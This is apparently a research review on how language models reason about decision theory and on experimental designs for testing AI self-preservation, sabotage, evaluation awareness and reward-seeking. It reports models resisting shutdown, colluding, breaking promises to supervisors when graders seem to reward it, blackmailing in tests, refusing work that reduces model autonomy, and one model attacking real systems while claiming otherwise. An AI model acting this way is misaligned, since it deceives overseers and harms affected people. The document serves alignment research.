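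The lean towards EDT has persisted. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably. In later figures from DTBench's makers, the correlation between capability and rejection of CDT is 0.97 for Anthropic's models, about 0.8 across all developers and 0.55 for OpenAI's models, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Among Anthropic's flagship models, the lean correlates just as strongly with release date, so something other than capability that changed between generations, such as the training text, could be responsible.

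Saying that more capable models "lean towards EDT" is also loose, and it is safer to say that they reject CDT more often than less capable models do. EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) agree on nearly all of the benchmark's questions, since both usually recommend taking one box and both recommend cooperating with an exact copy. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory is correct, each chose FDT in all 100 attempts.

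A few of the attitude questions measure more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as a CDT answer, but a model could answer no just because it thinks the programmer wouldn't care.

Models may also recognise famous puzzles and their close relatives. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models in Newcomb-like problems, partly avoids this by using an algorithm to vary the themes, payoffs and probabilities of 64 problems. Fifteen leading models gave 5,760 answers and sided with EDT 84% of the time on average. They answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7% of those about CDT. A model that can't work out what CDT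 recommends is unlikely to have considered the theory and rejected it. Part of the apparent preference for EDT may therefore come from a habit of multiplying payoffs by the probabilities the problem supplies, which usually gives EDT's answer. That habit can't fully explain the preference in a model like Fable 5, which makes few mistakes about either theory.

### Seven models and two puzzles

An informal survey in early 2026 tested four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) on Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the second, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time she wakes she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

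"Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, about 50 wakings would follow heads and about 100 would follow tails. "Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and, in their view, waking gives her no evidence about how it landed, since she already knew she would wake at least once. The thirder answer follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that made the factory agent almost certain it was in a simulation.

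All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, about 39% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which was the most common answer.

A follow-up question asked whether the models would change their minds if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. It is tempting to conclude that the two that switched had no principles and were just attracted by the million dollars. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, switching is what EDT recommends:

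- Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991.
- Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010.

Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to taking two. Grok got roughly the same two figures but still took one box. DeepSeek reasoned more like an EDT agent, while Grok seems to have been defending an answer it had already given. A model that assumed a perfect predictor could have stayed with one box without contradicting itself.

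The survey recorded only one or two answers from each model, so the unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. If each model took one box 90% of the time, all seven would do so in 48% of such surveys. Seven identical answers make it unlikely that the models choose at random, but the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers may not be independent. In a similar informal test in 2025, some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but unusual among academic philosophers.

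The wording probably mattered too, since the prompt asked for the models' "personal" answers. Qwen3-Max declined to give any when asked again. The models' reported confidence also varied between attempts, and ChatGPT switched which of the two puzzles it reported more confidence on. The survey is good evidence that one-boxing was a common answer among leading models of the time, but it can't show why they gave that answer.

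### Playing an opponent of known similarity

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten choices at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
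|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps abruptly from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs from never to always over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more often as similarity rises |

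The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate every time at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, as a CDT agent would. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker it could not control.

Haiku's result fits neither theory, because if 80% similarity is a reason to cooperate, 100% should be a stronger one. When the prompt named the benchmark that the score supposedly came from, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with similarity and stayed high from 60% upwards. This suggests that the earlier fall had more to do with the prompt than with any stable view about copies.

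Kundu and colleagues also had another AI check the models' reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the model's own payoff was an important consideration in every condition, while concern for the two players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that "an agent like me will choose as I do" became steadily more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models mostly seem to have cooperated because they expected it to raise their own payoff, which is the motive that ECL relies on. The simpler explanation that they were trained to be nice doesn't fit models that defect whenever similarity is low or unmentioned.

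The choices also changed in roughly the right way when the researchers altered the payoffs. Za, Panos and Cuheln, whom Kundu and colleagues cite, found that models cooperate when they expect an opponent to reach the same conclusion, and that whether the opponent is the same model matters less. This is also the right policy under the theory, because two instances of one model with very different instructions may choose differently.

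The responses were less sensible in other respects. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt gave a measure of difference instead of similarity, although the information was equivalent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which gave them no new evidence about their opponent.

Cooperation in these games benefits the players but may harm everyone else. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users, as the factory's budget agent and its auditor might.

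### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe what the models seemed to be doing. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a similarity equilibrium, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that similar players may change too.

Suppose that two players in a symmetric game both follow strategy *s*, and one of them considers switching to *s*′. Let *b* be the probability, in that player's view, that the other makes the same switch. With probability 1 − *b* the other carries on with *s*. The pair is in a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s*′,

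*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × *u*(*s*′, *s*′) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(*s*′, *s*),

where *u* is the player's payoff, with its own strategy listed first.

If *b* is 0, the other player never follows, and the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, as with exact copies, the other player always follows, so *s* must be the strategy that is best for them when both use it. Values between 0 and 1 cover the cases between ordinary game theory and EDT's reasoning about copies.

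Suppose the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. At *b* = 0.6, a player in a pair of defectors who switches to cooperation expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so mutual defection is unstable. A player in a pair of cooperators who switches to defection expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which is less than 2, so mutual cooperation is stable. Both results reverse below *b* = 1/2, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues report for their version of the game.

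The earlier calculation for near-copies made a stricter assumption, that the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q* and otherwise does the opposite. With these payoffs, that rule recommends cooperation only above 75%. In their written reasoning, the models most often assumed that an opponent who didn't match them would defect, which again gives a threshold of 50%. A few assumed, as in the earlier calculation, that the opponent would do the opposite. Because the scores came in steps of ten, the 50% threshold recommends cooperating from 60% and the 75% threshold from 80%. The six models settled on full cooperation within that range. This is a surprisingly good fit, though other rules could produce switches in the same range.

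When the models reasoned for longer, their behaviour came closer to the equilibrium. But the theory fitted their behaviour less well in a game with more than two players, where each contributes to a common fund. Kundu and colleagues prove that full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this game once *b* exceeds 1/2, as in the two-player game, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating in it.

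The result is useful even when similarity is imperfect. In any symmetric two-player game, each player's payoff in a similarity equilibrium falls short of the best shared outcome by at most (1 − *b*) times the gap between the game's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If that gap is 3 and *b* is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 0.15. But some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1.

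Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of behaviour and don't try to say whether an ideally rational agent should follow it. A causal decision theorist would reject it, because one player's switch doesn't cause the other's. The good fit also doesn't show that a model follows EDT in general. A model may read "80% similar" as "the opponent will copy you 80% of the time" and calculate its expected payoff, without any view on whether correlation is a reason to act.

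### When the similarity score means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the opponent will choose in this game. To test whether models notice this, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were existing benchmarks, on subjects from Newcomb-like problems and moral dilemmas to everyday interests. One was a set of prisoner's dilemmas played under similarity signals, which is about as relevant as possible. The last two were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses.

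The source of the score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated because random numbers matched. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the dice and coins carried no information, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score reached 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

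This is the best evidence in the study that the models were partly following a cue. They often assumed that a number labelled "similarity" was relevant and reasoned fairly well from that assumption, whereas a careful EDT agent would first ask how the score was produced. Anyone who could insert a false score into an agent's instructions could use it to make the agent cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues then computed real similarity scores for five models by comparing their answers on four benchmarks, and showed the models these scores when they played each other. Scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were so low that the models almost always defected. Scores from moral dilemmas and personality questions were higher, and the models obtained about 72% of the gain available from full cooperation. Whether the models cooperate therefore depends largely on which score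 they see, and it isn't obvious which score better predicts how they will play.

### Constitutions based on cosmic norms

None of these games involves aliens. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tests whether written instructions can steer models towards ECL and towards the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. It started with 37 principles modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to each principle. Five represented ethical traditions, including Kantian, consequentialist and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A final step combined the amendments into a constitution, with the cosmic host assigned a probability of 10% in one version and 90% in another.

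Models then chose between answers in 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, with or without a constitution in the prompt. In each scenario, one answer prioritized human welfare, another the reduction of suffering, and a third alignment with cosmic norms. Most models went through the scenarios three times.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, an increase of 17 points, or about 15 of 90 answers. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only 3 points, or about three answers, which could easily be chance. Gemini's increase is harder to attribute to chance, but the 90 answers cover only 30 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could account for much of it.

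Other models responded differently to the same text. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but it mostly chose reducing suffering instead, and its cosmic answers rose by only 4 points. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often than before. With the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 15 points less often. Either taking the stated probability seriously or copying the document's general attitude could explain this.

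One of the project's tests removed all mention of aliens, simulations and the cosmos from the constitution and kept only the decision theory, such as choosing policies that one would want similar agents to follow and standing by commitments. Gemini 3 Pro shifted 17 points with the full constitution and 25 with the decision theory alone. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shifted 12 points and 26 points. These shifts should have shrunk if the models had been reacting to the cosmic vocabulary.

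This result counts against simple word-matching. But the shorter constitution also left out all references to human welfare and a rule that prioritised preventing severe suffering over other aims. These passages favoured the other two answers, so removing them could have increased the share of cosmic answers even if decision theory played no part. One scenario, involving trillions of simulated beings in intense suffering, suggests that this happened. Several models that had chosen the cosmic answer without a constitution switched to preventing suffering after reading the full one, and most of them cited the priority rule.

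The version of Qwen3 that reasons at length gave a more inventive justification in that scenario: if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, nobody could trust them as partners, so tolerating it would undermine cosmic cooperation. The version that answers without reasoning at length kept the cosmic answer. The reasoning version's reply at least applies the theory to a case not spelled out in the constitution, but it is only one reply, and the model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

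The project also gave models attitude questions from the 2024 dataset. With the 90% constitution in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards EDT, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12, and GPT-5.1's moved 6. Opus 4.5 could therefore become noticeably more sympathetic to EDT while hardly ever preferring the cosmic host. This is consistent, because a one-boxer need not believe that distant civilisations have norms worth following.

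Gemini's behaviour in a panel discussion makes its steerability less impressive. In two runs with the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to invent passages expressing a 90% probability and attributed them to the document. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrected it by quoting the document, and in one run it accused them of inventing a more comfortable text. The error did not recur in later attempts, so it may have been a fault in that release. Still, Gemini can't have been reasoning closely from its instructions in those two runs if it misremembered them this badly.

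In the panels without a constitution, no model brought up cosmic or acausal ideas. Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble defending such ideas even when given Bostrom's argument. In a debate between two copies, the one told to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host had mostly conceded to its critic after about 24 turns. Models can describe these arguments, but there is little sign that they apply them unless a prompt raises the subject.

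### Reasoning, recall or compliance

An experiment with Kimi K2.6 shows that training can also change which decision theory a model endorses. Researchers trained the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The researchers collected 16 attempts at each problem, scored each attempt by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that scored above average. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages −0.07 and a defector 1.07, so training favours defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

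After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On DTBench's attitude questions, about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT. This shows that a model's stated decision theory can be a by-product of what its training rewarded. It doesn't show how much ordinary training with several agents would shift a model's views, because the researchers designed this training to produce the effect with few resources.

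The trained model's opinion also depended on how the researchers asked the question. It said that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it said yes in none of 20 attempts, the same as before training. LessWrong writers are well known for recommending cooperation here, so a model with a settled view should have answered both questions the same way. In a separate informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but only one when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

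Recall and deference therefore explain much of what models say about the famous puzzles. They explain less of the similarity experiment, where most models switched from defecting to cooperating at about the point a calculation would recommend. That looks like real reasoning, although the models often accepted its main premise, the similarity score, without checking it. In the constitution experiment, the simplest explanation for most of the shifts is that the models were following the prompt. Gemini's response to the decision theory alone may be an exception, but nobody has repeated the test with a scrambled constitution of the same length, or with the rule about suffering left in.

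An agent deciding whether to cooperate with a distant civilisation would not be given a similarity score, so it would have to estimate the correlation between their decisions itself. Kundu and colleagues tested something close to this by having models read one another's benchmark answers and explanations and judge how alike they were. The models gave high ratings even on Humanity's Last Exam, where their answers differed widely. The ratings also depended more on the model doing the judging than on the model being judged. If models can't reliably judge how similar they are to another language model whose reasoning they have just read, their estimates for an alien they have never observed would be very unreliable.

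## What evidence could confirm or refute the predictions

In most experiments so far, the models' behaviour has at least two possible explanations. A better test would put an agent in a situation where the prediction and the main competing explanation imply different behaviour.

| Prediction | What should happen if it is right | Rival explanation | Test that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
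| Power-seeking | An agent protects itself more when staying on would help its goal | It learned a habit of finishing tasks, or is imitating stories about rebellious AIs | Give it a goal that shutdown would serve, such as saving electricity |
| Good conduct under simulation uncertainty | It behaves better if it thinks simulators reward good behaviour | It thinks its developers are testing it | Teach two copies opposite facts about what simulators reward |
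| Correlated cooperation | It cooperates more when its own choice is better evidence about its partner's | It reacts to the word "similar", or training made it generous | Keep the similarity score fixed and change how well such scores have predicted partners' choices |
| Distorted beliefs | After reasoning about distant superintelligences, it changes its mind about who wrote its instructions, and acts on this | Long, strange texts confuse it | Have it reason for as long about something equally strange that involves no simulators |
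| Deference to cosmic norms | It follows a rule because it thinks other civilisations hold it | It copies the attitude of its prompt | Keep the prompt's tone and swap the rule that the civilisations hold |

In the first test, suppose the factory agent's goal is to cut the site's electricity use, and its own servers are the largest load left. If it values survival only as a means to its goal, it should accept shutdown here but have a reason to resist when its goal is profit. If it resists equally in both cases, its goal doesn't explain the resistance. If it accepts shutdown in both, the prediction fails for this agent, perhaps because training made it compliant.

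### Changing one belief at a time

The simplest method is to give an agent the same job twice and change one thing it believes. To test whether wide knowledge leads to power-seeking, researchers could give one copy of the factory agent a handbook about its developers, its servers and its off switch, and another copy an equally long handbook about pump maintenance. Both copies would have the same goal, tools and opportunities. But a language model has already learned about off switches in training, so the first handbook would mostly make it more likely to consider its own off switch.

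Changing only one factor in an experiment is hard. In their study of sabotage, Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four settings: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research threatened to replace it. In the threatening version, the research would alter a model with the same name as the tested model. In the other version, it would alter an "experimental candidate model", but the tested model might still treat that candidate as its replacement.

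Another AI played the user and was told to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made a harmless task look suspicious. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's maths into one that trained models to solve homework problems when they should have been teaching. The researchers therefore dropped the instruction to look for misbehaviour from some scenarios. They confirmed no sabotage, so the comparison couldn't show whether the threat of replacement makes sabotage more likely. It was more informative about refusals, which depended mainly on the purpose of the research. For instance, two Claude models often refused to help with work that would reduce models' autonomy.

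Both versions of a scenario may also look like tests. Souly and colleagues asked models to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time. But the models judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work, probably because few companies would yet give an AI such a task. A scenario about messages from another civilisation would be even harder to pass off as real.

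### Comparing what a model says with what it does

A model's answers about its own behaviour can be wrong and can depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its attack on real systems, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see.

Anthropic also asked its unreleased research model, which had broken into strangers' systems, whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with its task. It usually argued that its targets were simulated, or narrowed what it was doing, so its actions did not quite contradict its answers. To find out whether the model would do as it said, researchers have to convince it that its target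 is real and see whether it stops.

A test of cooperation with distant agents must also require the model to give up something that matters to its goals, which imaginary points in a thought experiment may not. Researchers could instead tell the factory agent that it needs $10,000 to meet its quarterly target, and let it spend some of that money on something that only distant agents would value. They could first ask a separate copy how much it would spend. If the copy answers $500 but the agent with the budget spends nothing, the copy's answer was probably just a summary of an argument it had read.

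### Training a known goal and then teaching a fact

Researchers usually don't know what goal a model has, so they can't be sure how a new belief should change what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first training models with known goals. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. One tried to please users, another OpenAI's leadership, and the third the "grader", the automated process that scores a model's work during training.

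They then taught the models invented facts by synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of made-up articles, memos and transcripts that all treat a claim as true. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and that users prefer another, while a second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what users and graders wanted and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

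On short programming tasks, the version trained to please the grader used the first style 81 percentage points more often when it believed the grader preferred that style and users didn't than when it believed the opposite. The method identified the right target for all three versions on these tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because it had learned its goal less thoroughly.

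The opposing facts were necessary because an earlier attempt with one fact at a time had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A test of cosmic norms could easily fail in the same way, because an agent that learned that distant civilisations prize restraint might conclude that its developers do too. Researchers would need to teach it that the civilisations and its developers want different things, then see which it follows.

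Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse |
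|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it learned anything about the grader, so the documents did not cause the dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewards honesty removed most of it. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

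This is the best available evidence for the mechanism behind anthropic capture, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought an unseen observer wanted. But a grader had rewarded this model throughout its training, and no simulator has ever visibly rewarded an AI, so the result doesn't show that a model would care as much about an observer it had only read about.

### Whether the model believes what it has learned

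The method works only if the model believes the documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume this, because the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Checking whether the model has adopted the belief is about as hard as finding out what an unmodified model believes.

Højmark and colleagues found that their models could reliably state the new facts when asked, but often failed to recall them in the middle of a complicated task. A model that ignored a fact about simulators might have disbelieved it, failed to recall it or not cared about it. Researchers would have to rule out the first two before concluding that it didn't care.

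*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models absorb invented facts best when the training documents agree with each other and state the claim directly. It mattered much less whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This helps with teaching a model about aliens, because no credible institution has findings to cite.

A simpler approach would be to state the fact in the prompt, but a model may not believe a strange claim there, or may see it as a trap. When Højmark and colleagues put users' and graders' preferences into prompts, one model followed the users because it expected the graders to reward that. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to train a model once, on documents about many facts, to accept whatever appears inside a special tag. This worked almost as well as training the model separately on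 each fact in some tests and fell short in others, but it improved as the number of training facts grew. If it keeps improving, researchers could test hundreds of claims about simulators and civilisations without training a new model for each.

### Changing an internal signal

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal of being tested in six models with public weights. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, and averaged the differences:

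*v* = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator").

The result is a direction that runs from "evaluator" to "real user", and new activations can lie closer to either end. The researchers used it to distinguish ordinary conversations from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen conversation fell closer to the "real user" end than a randomly chosen benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

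But this signal hardly predicted whether a model's answer would show signs that it thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no such signs. The correlation between the signal and these signs never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation for a random direction. Researchers who relied only on what models write could therefore disagree with researchers who relied only on this signal about which prompts seem like tests.

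Heidari and colleagues then added the direction to some models' activations while the models were answering. Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Pushing the other way had little effect, since the score was already close to zero. Very strong pushes made one model return empty answers. These results show that the direction can affect what a model says about being tested, but the researchers didn't measure whether believing it is being tested makes a model behave better.

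Anthropic suppressed similar signals in its model Claude Mythos Preview and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Some of its refusals may therefore have depended on suspecting a test. Its restraint about seeking power probably depended less on that suspicion, unless the suppression missed part of the signal.

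Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment for simulations outside the universe. It would need separate signals for "simulated" and "tested". Researchers could check the "simulated" signal by asking the model whether an email it sends will reach anyone. They could then see whether pushing that signal towards "real" makes the factory agent more careful with other people's money.

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning need a neutral control, because any interference can change behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its research model's reasoning saying that the surroundings were real, the model always backed off. A neutral sentence in the same place raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to only 14%, so the interruption alone can't explain the result.

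### Following a trend

Instrumental convergence implies that more capable agents should find more ways to protect themselves, unless training gives them reasons not to. Comparing released models is a poor test of this, because each generation also differs in its safety training. For example, Claude models stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's test as they became more capable, but Anthropic had also changed how it trained them.

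A better test compares versions of a model saved during a single training run. Højmark and colleagues did this with four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks, training 36 copies of each version on different facts. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The models' preferences among those other three changed much less.

That last comparison matters because later versions might have been better at absorbing the documents. If so, they should have responded more strongly to every fact they learned, including those that didn't involve the grader. But the trend comes from one training run, and was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

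Heidari and colleagues found that stated test awareness increased during the training of Olmo3-32B. Signs of it appeared in 0.9% of answers from the version that had only learned to predict text and 6.1% of answers from the final version, which reasons before answering. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. If awareness keeps rising, researchers will find it harder to tell whether later models behave better because their goals improved or because they recognise the tests.

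### How many scenarios a test needs

Suppose researchers run 30 scenarios three times under each of two conditions, giving 90 answers per condition. If the answers are independent and about half of them show the behaviour, the standard error of the difference between the conditions is

√(2 × 0.25/90) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

A real difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 21 points, for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most real effects could be smaller than that and go unnoticed.

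However, repeated answers to the same scenario aren't independent. If the factory agent hides an overspend once, it will probably hide it again when it sees the same ledger. Suppose half the variation in the answers comes from differences between scenarios and half from chance differences between runs. Three runs of a scenario then give only as much information as 1.5 independent answers, so the 90 answers give as much as 45 independent ones. If each condition uses different scenarios, the smallest detectable difference rises to 30 points.

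Using the same scenarios in both conditions helps considerably, because researchers can subtract each scenario's result in one condition from its result in the other, which largely cancels out differences between easy and hard scenarios. These differences would cancel completely if every scenario responded equally to the change, but some probably respond more than others. The lower rows of the table represent this with a correlation of 0.8 between the scenarios' underlying rates in the two conditions.

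| Design | Answers per condition | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 independent answers | 90 | 21 points |
| 30 scenarios, 3 runs, different scenarios in each condition | 90 | 30 points |
| Same 30 scenarios in both conditions, 3 runs, equal responses | 90 | 15 points |
| Same 30 scenarios, 3 runs, unequal responses | 90 | 19 points |
| Same 30 scenarios, 30 runs, unequal responses | 900 | 12 points |
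| Same 60 scenarios, 3 runs, unequal responses | 180 | 13 points |

Doubling the number of scenarios improves a test's sensitivity almost as much as running the original ones ten times as often, and makes it less likely that a few odd scenarios produced the result. The test of cosmic constitutions was about the size of the original example, so the 17-point shift in Gemini 3 Pro's answers was close to the smallest it could detect.

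Detecting rare behaviour requires far larger samples. If an agent never misbehaves in 90 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%. If the 90 trials are 30 scenarios run three times each, with the same result every time, the rate could be almost 10%. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a month could do a lot of harm at either rate.

### How far past behaviour constrains new behaviour

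Even unlimited data about an agent's past would not settle some predictions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a changed setting. They assumed that the observer sees the agent's past choices and their results, but not its world model. They also assumed that the agent knows what its actions do in the old setting and always picks the action it expects to work best.

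In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the past, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Treatment A worked for all of them, and treatment B worked for half. The observer still can't be sure that the AI will choose A, because the other 60% of patients might respond differently once the drug changes their blood pressure, and nobody has seen what the AI expects to happen to them.

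- In the worst case for A, it fails for all of those 60%, so it works for 40% of patients overall.
- In the best case for B, it works for all of them, so it works for 20% + 60% = 80% overall.

An AI that expected this would choose B, and nothing in its past behaviour rules that out.

The main theorem says that an observer can rule out an action only if some alternative's worst case beats that action's best case. In its simplest form, let *p* be the share of past cases that already resembled the new setting, and let *a* and *b* be the average results of A and B in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out B in favour of A only if

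*pa* > *pb* + (1 − *p*).

With the results above, *p* would have to exceed two-thirds. Even if A had always succeeded and B had always failed, more than half of the past cases would have to resemble the new setting. If an agent has never dealt with a simulator or another civilisation, *p* is zero for that situation, so the agent's record alone can't rule anything out.

The bound gets looser as the assumptions become more realistic. In the example, A's worst case falls 40 points short of B's best case. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the shortfall grows to about 55 points if the agent's beliefs about its old setting may be slightly wrong. If the agent pursues a substitute goal that matches good results on its designers' chosen measure 90% of the time, the shortfall is 64 points. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no action can ever be ruled out.

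These are worst cases over every world model that fits the record, including contrived ones that training would be unlikely to produce. Predictions from past behaviour could therefore still usually be right, but the theorem shows that guaranteeing them requires other information. Evidence about the agent's world model would help, and so would observing the agent in several deliberately altered settings, which Bellot and colleagues prove can tighten the bound. One way to do this is to teach the agent new facts and watch what it does.

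### What experiments on models cannot reach

Passing every test in the opening table for deference to cosmic norms would show that a model acts on a belief about other civilisations, but not whether that belief is true.

Astronomers can search for advanced civilisations with infrared telescopes, which might detect the waste heat that any civilisation running enormous computers must give off. Finding one would show that advanced civilisations arise and sometimes use energy on a large scale. If searches keep finding nothing, nearby civilisations that give off a lot of heat become less likely, but there could still be some that give off little, or some too far away for their light ever to reach us. More precise measurements of the curvature of space could make an infinite universe more or less plausible, though no measurement could confirm that space is infinite.

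Learning what distant minds want would be even harder. A message might reveal what one civilisation chose to tell strangers, but civilisations that send messages are probably not typical. Computer models of evolution could suggest which values tend to arise, though their assumptions would come largely from life on Earth.

Mathematicians could settle some of the theoretical disputes. In the argument about malign predictors, they might prove whether, for a given machine, a program that describes our world directly is shorter than one that goes through another civilisation. A precise statement of functional decision theory would let them work out when two similar agents count as running the same procedure. A proof can also end a line of inquiry, as Tarsney's did by showing that no convergent goal ranks every pair of situations. But a proof about ideal agents applies to a trained system only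 if the system meets its assumptions, and checking that requires experiments.

Experiments cannot establish that today's models resemble a superintelligence. Researchers can extrapolate from trends, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice that someone has edited their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have acted. Positive results carry over somewhat better than negative ones. If a current model protects itself because doing so serves its goal, that shows training can produce such an agent. A model that doesn't protect itself may just lack the ability, as GPT-5.5 seemed to in the hacking exercises.
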